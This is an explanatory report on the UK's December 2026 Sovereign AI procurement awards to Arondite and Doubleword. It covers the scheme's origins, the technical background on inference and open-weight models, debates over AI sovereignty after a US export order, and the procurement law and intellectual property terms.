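# The UK's first Sovereign AI procurement contracts, awarded to Arondite and Doubleword in December 2026

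## What was announced on 2 December 2026

On 2 December 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the United Kingdom's minister for artificial intelligence (AI), named the first two winners of the Sovereign AI Research and Development Procurement Scheme. Under the scheme, the government pays small British AI companies to develop technology that a public body needs and to test it in real use. Arondite, a defence technology company, won £3.1 million for work that should let the armed forces change the AI models they use without replacing the systems underneath. Doubleword, which specialises in running AI models efficiently, won £2 million to give government cheaper access to models running on computers in Britain.

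Arondite's contract is the only military one, but it accounts for about 61% of the £5.1 million awarded. The Cabinet Office announced the awards in a press release, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), the day after a Defence Investment Summit. Sovereign AI's *Procurement* lists the four problems the government set for companies when it opened the scheme to applicants in August: productivity in the National Health Service (NHS), AI for the armed forces, more efficient use of public computing, and the safe adoption of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Doubleword's project fits the computing problem. Neither the NHS problem nor the agents problem had a winner in December.

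The December contracts commit £5.1 million, a little under 3% of the "up to £180 million" that Sovereign AI gives as the total over the life of the procurement scheme. Wraight (2026), in *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*, reported that the next round would open on 7 December.

### What each company has to deliver

Arondite's project, Sovereign Harness, will add two AI capabilities to Cobalt, the company's existing software for connecting and directing military sensors, drones and other systems. The Royal Navy, the UK Commando Force and 16 Air Assault Brigade, the army's airborne formation, already use Cobalt. Sovereign Harness is meant to let a unit take a new AI model from another supplier and keep everything else. For example, a unit might want a better model for picking out vehicles in drone footage. If engineers built the current model deep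 into the software that shows the footage and directs the drone, changing it could mean rebuilding and retesting much of that software.

Doubleword's project is called His Majesty's Token Service. Over 18 months the company will give government access to leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, on what the Cabinet Office calls "UK sovereign infrastructure". Doubleword also aims to halve the cost of each unit of AI output. According to Wraight, it will first test the service on the AI Research Resource, the UK's publicly funded group of AI supercomputers, and will help officials compare open models with closed ones hosted overseas. The comparison will use real government work and cover performance, cost, speed and energy use.

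Both companies will do all their project development in the UK and keep the intellectual property they create. The promise about location covers only the development work on these two projects, so each company remains free to grow elsewhere. Arondite, for example, plans to open its first foreign office, in Oslo, with an investment of £35 million over five years. The promise also does not determine where the AI models or the chips come from.

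In its summary of the news, the government promises that British troops "will get new AI" that works in the toughest frontline conditions, which goes further than the contracts. Sovereign AI's *Making procurement work for Britain's AI startups* (2026) describes the work under the procurement scheme as developing, testing, piloting and validating new capabilities "before wider deployment". Troops already have Cobalt, but whether they get the additions to it will depend on how the tests go and on what the armed forces then decide to buy.

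### The ministers and the body that runs the scheme

Narayan is the minister for AI at the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government. It issued the news jointly with the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence. Two senior ministers also commented: John Healey, the Chancellor of the Exchequer (Britain's finance minister), and Wes Streeting, the Defence Secretary. Healey said that defence money "must work twice", by equipping the forces and by helping British business, while Streeting spoke of advancing defence innovation. Narayan argued more broadly that the country needs "sovereign AI capabilities" for its security and economy, and AI that is robust, accessible and affordable.

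The word "sovereign" has two meanings here. A sovereign capability, in Narayan's phrase, is roughly one that a country can keep using and changing without the consent of another state or a foreign company. Sovereign AI is also the name of the government body that runs the procurement scheme. *UK Sovereign AI Unit* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, records that the body began in the UK's science department in 2025, chaired by James Wise, a venture capitalist at Balderton Capital. Since its launch in April 2026, it has offered British AI companies investment, time on public supercomputers and contracts.

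Sovereign AI chooses each of the four problems with at least one other public body, according to the government's August press release, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026). The Ministry of Defence is the partner for the military problem and the Department of Health and Social Care for the NHS one. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security, helps with the problem on AI agents. The business and science department leads on the computing problem, together with a laboratory at ARIA, the state's agency for high-risk research. The £100 million available in August had been raised by ministers to £180 million by December.

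### Trained models, inference and tokens

Doubleword's contract in particular is hard to understand without a few technical terms. Suppose a government department receives letters from the public and wants a short summary of each for its staff.

It might use an AI model, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called parameters, or weights. At first these numbers are more or less random, and the program produces nonsense. During training, the developer runs a great deal of text through the program, and an automatic procedure repeatedly makes small adjustments to the numbers until the program is good at predicting what comes next. Further training then teaches it to follow instructions. The trained model is, in practice, a large file of numbers and the software that calculates with them. Its ability to summarise a letter comes from those numbers, not from rules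 written by anyone at the department.

Inference means running that trained model. Each time an official puts in a letter and gets back a summary, the computer performs inference. The developer pays most of the cost of training before the first letter arrives, but each letter adds to the cost of inference. The Cabinet Office describes running trained models as a growing share of the cost of using AI, and Doubleword has undertaken to reduce that cost.

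Companies count and price inference in tokens. A token is often a short word and sometimes part of a longer one; a model might process "procurement" as "procure" and "ment". An English token averages roughly three-quarters of a word, so a 750-word letter is about 1,000 tokens and a 75-word summary about 100. If the department summarises 100,000 such letters, the model processes about 110 million tokens, including the summaries. At an invented price of £2 per million tokens, the job costs £220, and halving the price would reduce that to £110.

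For letters, the saving is trivial. It starts to matter when thousands of officials use models all day, or when AI agents work through long files repeatedly and produce far more text than anyone will read. A lower cost per token does not guarantee a lower total bill. If the price halves and officials use three times as many tokens, the government spends 50% more than before, though it may get much more work for the money. Doubleword's 50% target concerns the cost of each unit of output, which for a language model most naturally means a token, and not the size of the government's AI budget.

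### Open-weight and closed models

The department also has to choose between an open-weight model and a closed one. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file of numbers, as Meta did with its Llama models, so the department can run the model on its own machines or pay a British company to do so. The letters can then stay on computers that the department has chosen. The developer of a closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT, keeps the file. The department sends each letter to computers belonging to the developer, or to a company the developer has licensed, and receives the summary back.

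A department that uses a closed model depends on its supplier, which can raise the price, alter the model or stop offering it, and the department can do little except look for another supplier. A copy of an open-weight model keeps working whatever its developer later decides, but the department, or a company working for it, must find the computers, keep them running and deal with faults. An open-weight model may also not be fully open, because its developer can keep the training data secret and attach conditions to how the weights are used.

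Whether a model's weights are public does not determine where it runs. A licensed company could run a closed model in a British data centre, and a British official could use an open-weight model on a machine abroad. Doubleword's contract combines open weights with British computers, which gives the government control over both its copy of the model and the machine that runs it. The model itself may still have been trained by a company anywhere in the world, and the government would depend on that company, or a rival, for a better version. Meryem Arik, Doubleword's chief executive, made a modest claim for the service, telling Wraight that it gives government "a real choice of models".

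Arondite's project addresses dependence differently. A commander who can replace a model quickly is less exposed to any one supplier, whether its model is open-weight or closed.

### Contracts, purchases, grants and investments

Governments can put money into a company in several ways, and reports of "backing" for start-ups often don't distinguish between them. In November 2026, three weeks before the December awards, the Royal Navy agreed a deal worth several million pounds to deploy Arondite's software across the UK Commando Force (Ministry of Defence, *UK Commandos to get AI-enabled edge from British scale-up Arondite*, 2026). That deal is close to an ordinary purchase, in which a customer pays for an existing product and uses it.

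In a research and development contract, the customer pays for work on something that is not yet ready to buy. The British government's *Guidance on Exempted Contracts* (2025) explains when such work falls outside the main procurement rules. Its list of qualifying work runs from "fundamental" research with no particular use in view, through "applied" research with a specific objective, to "experimental" development, which uses existing knowledge to create or substantially improve products and services, and the building and testing of prototypes. The exemption does not cover commercial production, so a contract that includes making the tools for a factory does not qualify. The list can be used to classify the December projects whichever legal route a public body takes. Cobalt already exists, and the navy has paid to deploy it, but the two capabilities of Sovereign Harness are still unproven,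 which puts Arondite's new work near the experimental end of the list.

A public body that pays for a prototype has not ordered the finished product. According to the guidance, a body that wants both can run a single competition covering the research and the later purchase. Without such an arrangement, a company whose test succeeds has evidence and a satisfied first customer, but it must still win an order. There is also a real chance that the customer pays for a test that fails, a risk that ordinary buyers try to avoid by choosing something already in use.

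Sovereign AI also has a grant programme for what it calls strategic assets, at present data collections for AI and automated laboratories. The notice for the *Sovereign AI Strategic Assets Grants Programme* gives planned total spending of up to £160 million over four years, subject to approvals. The government is not a customer when it gives a grant. If a company uses the money to build a dataset that other British AI firms can use, the grant has achieved its purpose, even if no government department ever uses the data. Doubleword, by contrast, must provide the government with a service that officials can try out on their own work.

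Sovereign AI makes equity investments of up to £10 million at a time in young companies, on market terms, and receives part of the company in return. If it invested £2 million in a company worth £20 million after the investment, the state would own a tenth of the company, share in the gain if it grew, and could lose the whole sum if it failed. Doubleword's contract is also worth £2 million, but a contract does not in itself give the state any shares. Doubleword keeps the intellectual property, so if its software later sells well abroad, the company and its shareholders will take the profit. The government's return will have to come from cheaper inference and from having a British supplier to buy it from.

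## Why the government began backing British AI companies, 2025 to 2026

Sovereign AI grew out of a plan for economic growth. Keir Starmer's Labour government took office in July 2024 and within days asked Matt Clifford, a technology investor, to work out how Britain could gain from AI. His answer, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), came out on 13 January 2025. Its first part covered foundations such as computing power, the second covered the use of AI in daily life, and the third was titled "Secure our future with homegrown AI". According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, Clifford wanted a new unit, UK Sovereign AI, to form joint ventures with private companies, invest in AI companies and help new ones get started.

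Ministers took up the idea the same day. In their formal reply, the UK government's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), they promised a team to support "national champions at the frontier of AI". Starmer justified this in the foreword by saying that some countries would make the breakthroughs and export them, and the rest would have to import them. The team was to offer companies computing power, public data, help in bringing talented people to Britain and introductions to the national security community. The list did not include buying anything from them. However, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the UK Parliament that the team would have "the agility of the Vaccines Task Force", which in 2020 had ordered Covid-19 vaccines before anyone knew which would work.

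In the summer of 2025 Innovate UK, the state's innovation agency, offered £1.6 million in grants through *Sovereign AI*, the first competition under that name. Arondite's contract alone is worth nearly twice as much. Projects had to cost between £50,000 and £120,000 and last at most three months. A grant could cover up to 70% of a small company's costs, so there was enough for about 19 projects of the largest size. The agency wanted technology at levels 3 to 5 on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 (basic principle) to 9 (proven in use), and it accepted tests on simulated data. Defence was among the themes. Winners had to show that an idea could work in principle, but no public body committed to trying it afterwards.

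By January 2026 ministers had set aside up to £500 million for Sovereign AI, which had also begun to pay for data, including a drug discovery dataset made by a consortium called OpenBind. The UK government's progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), added "the ambition to be a great customer", particularly of start-ups, an aim that had been missing a year earlier.

### What Sovereign AI offers a company

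Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, launched Sovereign AI on 16 April 2026 at Wayve, a British company that makes self-driving technology. The government's announcement, *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*, likened the new body to a venture capital fund "with the muscle of the state behind it". Sovereign AI's first equity investment went to Callosum, a London company founded by two Cambridge PhDs. Callosum writes software that can split an AI task across different kinds of chip, so that each part runs on the chip that does it best.

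Six other companies received time on the AI Research Resource, the public supercomputers on which Doubleword will later test its service for government. Each start-up can use up to a million GPU hours for free. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the chips that do most AI calculation, and a million hours is about six weeks' use of a thousand of them. Twig Bio and Prima Mente work on biology, Odyssey on models that simulate the physical world, Cursive on AI agents, and Cosine on coding agents for defence and other sensitive users.

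The sixth company was Doubleword. The government described its software as a way for regulated organisations and public bodies to run and audit models in their own secure environments instead of depending on foreign cloud platforms. Officials chose all six companies through an open competition, on grounds that included strategic relevance and technical quality. Sovereign AI was therefore familiar with Doubleword well before it awarded the December contract, which is its second form of support for the company.

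Doubleword may also have a route to state investment. Free computing time gives the state no share in a company's later success, so Sovereign AI agreed a right of first refusal with "a number of" the six companies that received it. Under such a right, a company must offer the holder the chance to invest before it sells new shares to someone else. The holder can decline and has promised no money. The government did not name the companies that agreed, so Doubleword may not be one of them. This matters to the taxpayer because the procurement contract gives the state no shares either.

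Companies in which Sovereign AI invests also get help with visas. The Home Office should decide on a foreign recruit's visa within one working day, and the first ten visas for research staff are free for the company. The launch also included a £282 million offer for research and development, beginning with a call for new datasets, and a promise of "early procurement opportunities".

### A new prime minister and a new department

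Sovereign AI began in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, dismissed Kendall and abolished her department. In the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, he moved AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for dangers, to the Cabinet Office. A new AI Taskforce would steer overall strategy from the prime minister's office. Support for science and for growing companies went to an enlarged business department, and the digital service that builds government websites went to the culture department. Narayan, already the AI minister, moved to the Cabinet Office.

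The Institute for Government, a think tank, called the change "a mistake". It pointed out that the digital service had struggled to reform other departments when it was last in the Cabinet Office, and that three departments with wide briefs would find it harder to coordinate than one with a narrow brief. Sovereign AI is a fair test of this criticism. It is now close to the prime minister, which should help when it needs another department as a customer. But the business department leads the work on the computing problem in the procurement scheme, and the armed forces and the NHS will decide for themselves what to buy.

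Investment funding continued to grow. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) put the new funding for AI safety and British technology companies at more than £700 million. Four days before that Budget, ministers had promised Sovereign AI's investment fund an extra £60 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). In November the Cabinet Office said the Budget had added £140 million to the fund. The £60 million and £140 million figures may cover different things.

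Two investments followed in November. Sovereign AI and the state-owned British Business Bank backed Fractile, a chip designer based in Bristol and London, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026). The other investment, on 23 November, was in Agon, a defence company founded by Tristam Constant, a former British Army officer, and Junaid Hussain, who had earlier co-founded the defence company Cambridge Aerospace. Agon is building a "virtual battlefield", a simulation in which developers can train and test military AI more cheaply than on a real range. They could check, for example, whether a drone defence system still works after an enemy disrupts its communications.

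Agon raised $70 million in that round, at a valuation of $450 million, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026). The National Security Strategic Investment Fund is a government fund for technology with both civilian and military uses, and this was its first investment alongside Sovereign AI. Since Sovereign AI invests at most £10 million at a time, private investors, including the American firm Lux Capital, must have supplied much of the money. Agon also has an office in Berlin, and Constant said the company exists to build autonomous defence systems "in Europe, for Europe", a wider idea of sovereignty than the government's.

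### How far Britain depends on American companies

In November 2026 the trade publication Computer Weekly reported, from a freedom of information response, that ten of the Cabinet Office's eleven AI tools relied on models from US companies. The Cabinet Office leads on AI for the whole civil service and announced the December contracts. The count is a limited measure of dependence because it gives a little-used tool the same weight as one that hundreds of officials use every day, and it doesn't show how hard it would be to move any of the tools to another model.

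The underlying computing services are largely American too. The Next Web (2026) reported that 95% of central and local public bodies paid for hyperscale cloud services, meaning computing rented from the largest providers, in 2023/24. Of the £17.7 billion that public bodies spent with major technology suppliers, £9.9 billion went to those providers or their resellers. In the March 2026 debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Technology Sovereignty* (2026), a Labour MP cited the competition regulator's finding that Amazon has 40% to 50% of the British cloud market and Microsoft 30%.

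For years this was a worry about prices and bargaining power. The risk of suddenly losing access became concrete on 12 June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop any foreign national from using its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order used export control powers and covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it had to disable both models for all customers to comply. Officials apparently feared a jailbreak, a way round a model's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

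Starmer's government, then in its last weeks, asked Washington to make an exception for Britain. According to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*, the Telegraph heard from someone close to Donald Trump that the request had "zero chance" of success. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* reported that US officials had indicated they would rather lift the restrictions for everyone. They did so on 30 June. Sobhan's (2026) *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* reported that Fable 5 was due back worldwide the next day.

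For most British users, the practical loss was probably an interrupted trial and about three weeks with a slightly older model. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days when it became unavailable, as the London law firm Mishcon de Reya observed, so few organisations can have built much on it. Mythos 5 was open to only about 50 approved organisations. Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors kept working throughout. The Next Web wrote that hospitals, financial firms and government researchers lost tools without warning, but it named none of them.

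The order mattered more for the precedent it set than for the disruption it caused. Fortune (2026) described it as the first time Washington had effectively used a "kill switch" on foreign access to American AI, and a close ally had asked for an exception but did not get one. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says that in September Anthropic declined to give a newer model to Britain's AI Security Institute for testing, although similar American organisations received it.

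Sovereign AI had launched eight weeks before the order, so none of this created it. In January ministers had spoken of being a customer for start-ups, and in April of early procurement. The August competition came after the withdrawal, but the events of June are better seen as a new argument for a policy already under way.

### Four meanings of "sovereign"

In March 2026 MPs were already asking what ministers meant by "sovereign". Kendall had told a Commons committee that sovereign capability was about ensuring the country has "what it needs to become a global leader in AI" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A country could satisfy that definition while buying every model and chip from abroad. The government has also declined to list its sovereign capabilities, on national security grounds, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. People use the word for at least four properties: British ownership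 of the supplier, computers and data located in Britain, legal control over the system, and the ability to switch suppliers.

An AI tool can be British-owned and run in Britain but still depend on decisions made by the US government. For example, a hospital might use a tool that drafts letters to patients' family doctors. The company that sells it belongs to its British founders, and the tool runs in a data centre in Slough, so a minister could call it sovereign on either ground. But the company rents its computers from an American cloud provider, which also hosts the closed American model that writes the letters. If the US government ordered the model's developer to stop serving foreigners, the tool would no longer be able to draft them.

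The patients' data may also be within reach of US law. Computer Weekly's *US suspension of Anthropic models prompts AI sovereignty calls* cited a warning from the Open Rights Group, a campaigning organisation, that American authorities can demand data held in Britain by companies such as Amazon and Microsoft. Amazon and Oracle both sell what they call a sovereign cloud, which can guarantee where data is stored, but location alone doesn't exempt an American company from American law.

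As with the drone footage, whether the hospital can switch models depends on how deeply the engineers built the current one into the tool. Even if they could connect a different model in an afternoon, someone would have to check its letters before doctors relied on them. The hospital could be free to switch even if every supplier on its list were American.

Now suppose the hospital's own staff run an open-weight model on a machine in the basement. No foreign government can switch off that copy remotely, even though there may be no British company involved. Civil servants already know this approach. Lambert (2025) wrote about it in *Using self-hosted Large Language Models (LLMs) securely in Government* while working as a data scientist at the business department. The hospital gains control over the running system but can't claim to be supporting British industry, except perhaps through whoever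 sold it the machine.

In these terms, Arondite's project is about switching and Doubleword's about location and control. Neither would give Britain an advanced model of its own.

### British suppliers or the best models available

Ministers give two main reasons for backing domestic companies. The first is security. In June, Narayan said the American order had direct implications for defence because the most capable models now help to run drones and protect computer networks. The second is economic, because if AI becomes a large part of the economy, a country that only buys it will send much of the profit abroad.

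A third reason, bargaining power, combines the first two. After the withdrawal, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, answering for the government in the House of Lords, said that Britain should build strength in "key parts of the value chain" so that it has technologies others cannot do without. A country with something its allies need can bargain when they threaten to cut it off, without having to make everything at home. The Commons science committee doubted that this would work. Its report of 7 July, described in Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, used the June order as evidence against relying on leverage. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that partners could cut off access at a "whim". The order is strong evidence that Britain lacks leverage now, since Britain asked for an exemption and had nothing to offer that would secure one. Backing chip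 companies such as Fractile might change that over a decade, but contracts for £2 million or £3 million will not.

The argument against backing British companies is that the strongest models are American, Britain has no rival to them, and patients and taxpayers gain nothing from using a worse tool because it is British. Suppose, with invented figures, that the best American model saves an official 60 minutes a day, while the best one under British control saves 45. If the American model were unavailable for 19 days a year and the official had no substitute, it would still save about 57 minutes a day on average. It would have to be unavailable for a quarter of the year before the British-controlled model saved as much time. The government seems to accept this reasoning where quality matters most. The package in which Narayan said the country could not "rely entirely on technology built overseas"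 also included a laboratory to detect biological threats, supported by up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The averages aren't useful when a failure at the wrong moment can't be made up later. An official can catch up on letters, but a warship under attack by drones can't wait 19 days. The sum also leaves out the possibility of a permanent loss of access, which TechRepublic's *Anthropic Fable 5 Withdrawal Exposes Sovereign AI Risks* raised. The sensible policy therefore depends on the use, which is close to what the committee asked for. According to eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* (2026), the MPs wanted ministers to decide where Britain must own a capability, where it can share one and where access through a partner is enough, instead of building everything at home.

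For most public services, the June order is a reason to buy the best model and keep a tested replacement ready, but the replacement need not be British. Another American model would have been enough in June. If a broader American order were issued, a French model or an open-weight model running on a machine in Britain would work as well as a British one. The case for paying British companies in particular rests more on hopes of economic growth and on the few military and security uses where ministers want the engineers to be subject to British law.

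A company's ownership can also change after it receives public money. Google bought DeepMind, the best-known British AI laboratory, in 2014. The committee said promising technology was moving overseas because Britain had too few growth investors. If a foreign company bought Arondite or Doubleword, the government would keep only the rights it had written into its contracts or acquired with shares.

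## How the procurement scheme was designed, April to December 2026

When Sovereign AI launched in April 2026, its officials had decided to buy from start-ups but were still working out how. That month they published a request for information, a notice asking companies for their views before a competition opens, with replies due by 16 May. Stotles' *Request for Information*, a copy of the notice on a website that tracks public tenders, puts the value of the planned scheme at £80 million. Officials were considering contracts of up to £5 million, lasting 12 to 24 months, for demonstrators, which are versions good enough to prove that an idea works but not yet ready for sale.

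Healey announced the first competitions on 31 August, at a meeting of G20 finance ministers in North Carolina. By then the budget had grown to £100 million, and the largest possible contract had doubled to £10 million. Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*, a web page for applicants, still gave the total as £100 million on 9 September, so the increase to £180 million came in the twelve weeks before the December awards.

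The Budget may have supplied the extra £80 million for the procurement scheme. The Cabinet Office said the Budget added £140 million to the investment fund, which is £80 million more than ministers had promised beforehand, so the £140 million may have covered procurement as well as investment. But the Cabinet Office described all of it as money for the fund, and the matching amounts could be a coincidence.

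Each of these totals is a maximum. Salvador (2026), in *UK opens first challenges under £100 million AI procurement scheme*, pointed out that the government had not committed to spending the full amount on the first four problems. If later contracts also average about £2.55 million, as the first two do, £180 million would pay for roughly 70 of them.

The scheme also became narrower between April and August. Officials had planned to consider projects in any of Sovereign AI's five focus areas, as well as problems set by departments. By August a company could apply only if it had an answer to one of the problems on the government's list. This excludes some good ideas that no department has asked for, but it means every winner starts with a public body that wants the work done.

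### From application to trial

Salvador's article summarises the official competition guidance in enough detail to follow a company through the process. An example would be a hypothetical ten-person company in Leeds whose software finds hospital patients who have missed a follow-up appointment and offers them a new date.

Only UK-registered start-ups and small or medium-sized businesses that are developing AI in the UK can apply. Registration doesn't require British ownership, so a company could meet that test even if a Californian fund held most of its shares. The guidance sets no minimum for turnover, trading history, net assets or cash reserves, which public buyers often check and young companies often lack.

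The software must also be between levels 4 and 8 on the technology readiness scale. At level 4 it would work on sample records in the company's office, and by level 8 the finished system would have passed its tests in a working hospital. Innovate UK's 2025 grants stopped at level 5, so the procurement scheme can take a company much closer to a product.

The Leeds company first applies to join an approved supplier list, then submits a full proposal. Three groups assess it against published criteria: Sovereign AI's own team, the department with the problem (here Health and Social Care) and independent technical experts. Contracts can be worth £250,000 to £10 million, though the government expects most to be worth £1 million to £3 million. At least half the value must go directly on research and development services, so with a £1 million contract the company would have to spend at least £500,000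 on work such as designing and testing the software. It could presumably spend the rest on things like computers.

The government may pay a company upfront if the company can show that it is short of cash. Otherwise, a company that spends £80,000 a month on wages and rent and receives its first payment after six months would need £480,000 in the bank before it could take the job. Paying upfront moves some of the risk to the taxpayer. If the company collapses in the fourth month, the government may have paid for work it will never receive. The government has also dropped the financial tests that might have revealed the danger.

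Without those tests, the assessors have to rely on their judgement of the technology. Business Quarter's *UK opens £100m AI procurement drive* (2026) argued that public bodies tend to favour large, established suppliers because a failed project can disrupt essential services and cause political trouble. It called for rigorous technical assessment that did not recreate the old barriers. This is difficult because a nervous assessor can ask for so much evidence of past success that only an established company could supply it.

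The usual alternative for a technology company is a place on a framework, a list of suppliers that have agreed standard terms and that public bodies can buy from. Business Quarter put the value of the latest one for cloud computing, G-Cloud 15, at about £14 billion, nearly 80 times the procurement scheme's budget. A framework suits a company with a mature service to sell, which the Leeds company doesn't have yet. It can't easily finish its product without a hospital that will let it try the product out.

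The guidance set application deadlines of 1 October 2026, 1 December 2026 and 1 February 2027. Arondite and Doubleword must have applied by the first, because ministers announced their contracts on 2 December. They had a month to prepare their bids and waited about nine weeks for the announcement. Sovereign AI's briefing for suppliers on 7 September was fully booked, so other companies were interested too.

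The place of the round due to open on 7 December is less clear. Wraight calls it the second round, but under the August timetable the second round closed on 1 December. Most likely, the round opening on 7 December is the one with applications due eight weeks later, on 1 February, and Wraight was counting from the first awards. Officials may instead have moved the December deadline. If they kept it, companies that applied by 1 December are waiting for a decision while the next group prepares its applications.

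### The first four problems

Success is much easier to measure for some of the four problems than for others. It is probably easiest for computing efficiency, because a company can run the same job before and after its changes and compare the cost, time and electricity used. The business department works on this problem with ARIA's Scaling Inference Lab. Sovereign AI asks for new hardware or software that gets more from the public supercomputers as the government expands them, and for help with "heterogeneous" systems, which mix different kinds of chip.

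The NHS problem, set with the Department of Health and Social Care, is much broader. Companies may automate routine work, coordinate patients' care or help staff make decisions, and the results should cut costs and free capacity "at scale". The Leeds company could show in a few months that one hospital had fewer missed appointments, but not that the whole health service had gained. That would require many separate organisations to adopt the software and change how they work, which a contract of £1 million to £3 million won't pay for.

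The Ministry of Defence requires companies to make AI work on vehicles and ships, in the field and with soldiers fighting on foot. Military networks are often disconnected, and they handle information at different levels of secrecy. Sovereign AI describes "critical gaps in edge AI deployment", where edge AI means AI that runs on computers near where it is used instead of in a distant data centre. It also says the armed forces have a "high tolerance" for using immature technology quickly. This is slightly at odds with the scheme's minimum of readiness level 4, although technology at that level is still far from anything a soldier could rely on.

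The National Cyber Security Centre's problem concerns a decision that many organisations now face, which is whether to allow an AI agent and on what conditions. A head of information security might, for example, have to decide this for an agent that can read the company's email and pay its invoices. Sovereign AI wants a method, ideally automated, for judging the risk of a particular agent in a particular setting. Bidders could also propose ways to reduce the risk, such as monitoring what the agent does or restricting what it can access.

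Sovereign AI prefers solutions to the agents problem that can spread widely, such as those built on open-source frameworks, which are published code that others can use and change. This makes sense for security, because a method is more useful if everyone can check it. But it reduces the value of letting winners keep the rights to their work, one of the scheme's main attractions, because a winner will find it harder to charge for any part it has published for anyone to use.

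According to the government's August press release, *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services*, these first competitions are partly a test of the scheme, and the government will set more problems for companies to solve later.

### Research contracts and procurement law

The Procurement Act 2023 governs most large purchases by British public bodies. They must normally advertise the contract, judge bids by criteria they have announced and publish the result. A losing bidder can sue a body that breaks these rules. Research and development contracts can be exempt.

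The procurement scheme probably uses this exemption. Sovereign AI describes the work as "pre-commercial R&D", and the requirement to spend half of each contract on research and development services helps to show that the government is paying for research. The science department (DSIT), where Sovereign AI began, also set a close precedent. In the award notice for its *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, which covers up to eight identical contracts, DSIT cited section 3(6) of the Act and paragraph 22 of Schedule 2, and concluded that the Act does not apply to them.

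DSIT nevertheless published a notice inviting bids for the tutoring contracts and another announcing the award. So a department that uses the exemption can still run an open competition, but it has much more freedom to set the terms. That freedom matters to Sovereign AI because, under the ordinary rules, Britain's trade agreements give suppliers from many countries the right to compete for its larger public contracts, and it would be hard to reserve a competition for small British companies. But when a department uses the exemption, a company that thinks the assessors treated it unfairly has no claim under the Act.

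The exemption is also easier to challenge when the technology is mature. A project that starts at level 4 is plainly research, but one that ends at level 8 has produced a complete and tested system, which is close to an ordinary product. A rival could reasonably ask whether the government was developing something or just buying it.

Military contracts may qualify for a different exemption, on grounds of national security. In June 2026 ministers issued guidance for central government on when to use it, *PPN 025 Protecting the UK's national security through public procurement*. Where the exemption applies, officials can set aside some or all of the requirements for competition and transparency. They must justify using it for each purchase, because a contract is not exempt merely for being in a sector that ministers regard as critical. The guidance changes how officials should use an existing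 power but does not amend the Act.

The note probably made little difference to the December contracts. If they are research contracts, the Act does not cover them anyway, and ministers openly named the winners and the sums. The note could matter more if Sovereign Harness does well in its tests and the Ministry of Defence wants it for the whole army, because that purchase would no longer be research. The ministry could hold an ordinary competition, which another company might win, or argue that national security justified going straight to Arondite. To justify a direct award, it would need reasons specific to that purchase, such as keeping certain details of the system secret, and Arondite's earlier Sovereign AI contract would not be enough.

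### Who may do what with the software

The April notice distinguishes background intellectual property, which a company brings to a project, from foreground intellectual property, which it creates during the project. The company owns both and may sell them to anyone. The government receives the right to use the foreground property. Salvador describes this as a licence to use the project's outputs, data and results for public-sector purposes.

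Suppose Doubleword already has software that shares out work among the chips in a supercomputer, and during its £2 million contract it writes a new component that lets each chip handle twice as many requests. Doubleword could sell that component to a bank in Frankfurt the next day and owe the British government nothing. Officials could keep using it after the contract ended, and a local council probably could too, if "public-sector purposes" has its ordinary meaning. But the government could not sell the component or give it to a private company for that company's own business.

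The new component might not work without Doubleword's old software, which would make the government's right less valuable. The government could use the component for free but would have to pay for the old software, at a price Doubleword sets. The armed forces could face the same problem with Arondite, whose two new capabilities are additions to Cobalt, a product it already owned. Sovereign Harness is meant to make the armed forces less dependent on any one supplier of AI models, but it could also make them more dependent on the supplier of the software that the models plug into.

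Repairs could also be a problem if Doubleword closed, or if a foreign company bought it and lost interest in the British government as a customer. Officials could keep running the version they had, but to fix a fault or adapt the software to a new chip, another contractor would need the source code (the form of a program that engineers can read and change) and permission to work on it. A careful customer arranges this in advance, for example by having the supplier deposit the code with a third party, which releases it if the supplier goes out of business.

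The contract can't change the conditions that developers attach to the AI models on the service, because neither Doubleword nor the government owns those models.

The government's position is strongest on data and results. Departments can use the findings of Doubleword's model comparison whichever company they buy from later. For example, if a cheap open-weight model summarises letters as well as an expensive closed one, the government can act on that finding even if Doubleword's service fails.

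### Whether the public gets enough in return

One objection to these terms is that the public pays for the risky part of the work, while the company and its shareholders keep the profit if it succeeds. The April notice states that "Government is not intended to capture any economic value from the IP." Sovereign AI takes shares when it invests in a company, so it could have asked for shares here, or for a royalty on later sales.

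The government justifies the scheme's design mostly on the grounds of economic growth. Officials wrote in the notice that a public contract provides revenue and credibility to a start-up and helps it attract private investment. The government keeps a right to use the results, both to comply with procurement law and to retain the knowledge, but leaves the commercial value to the company. In its August article, Sovereign AI added that a company can take a product it has proved with government into other markets. If the company succeeds there, the public should benefit from the jobs and tax revenue.

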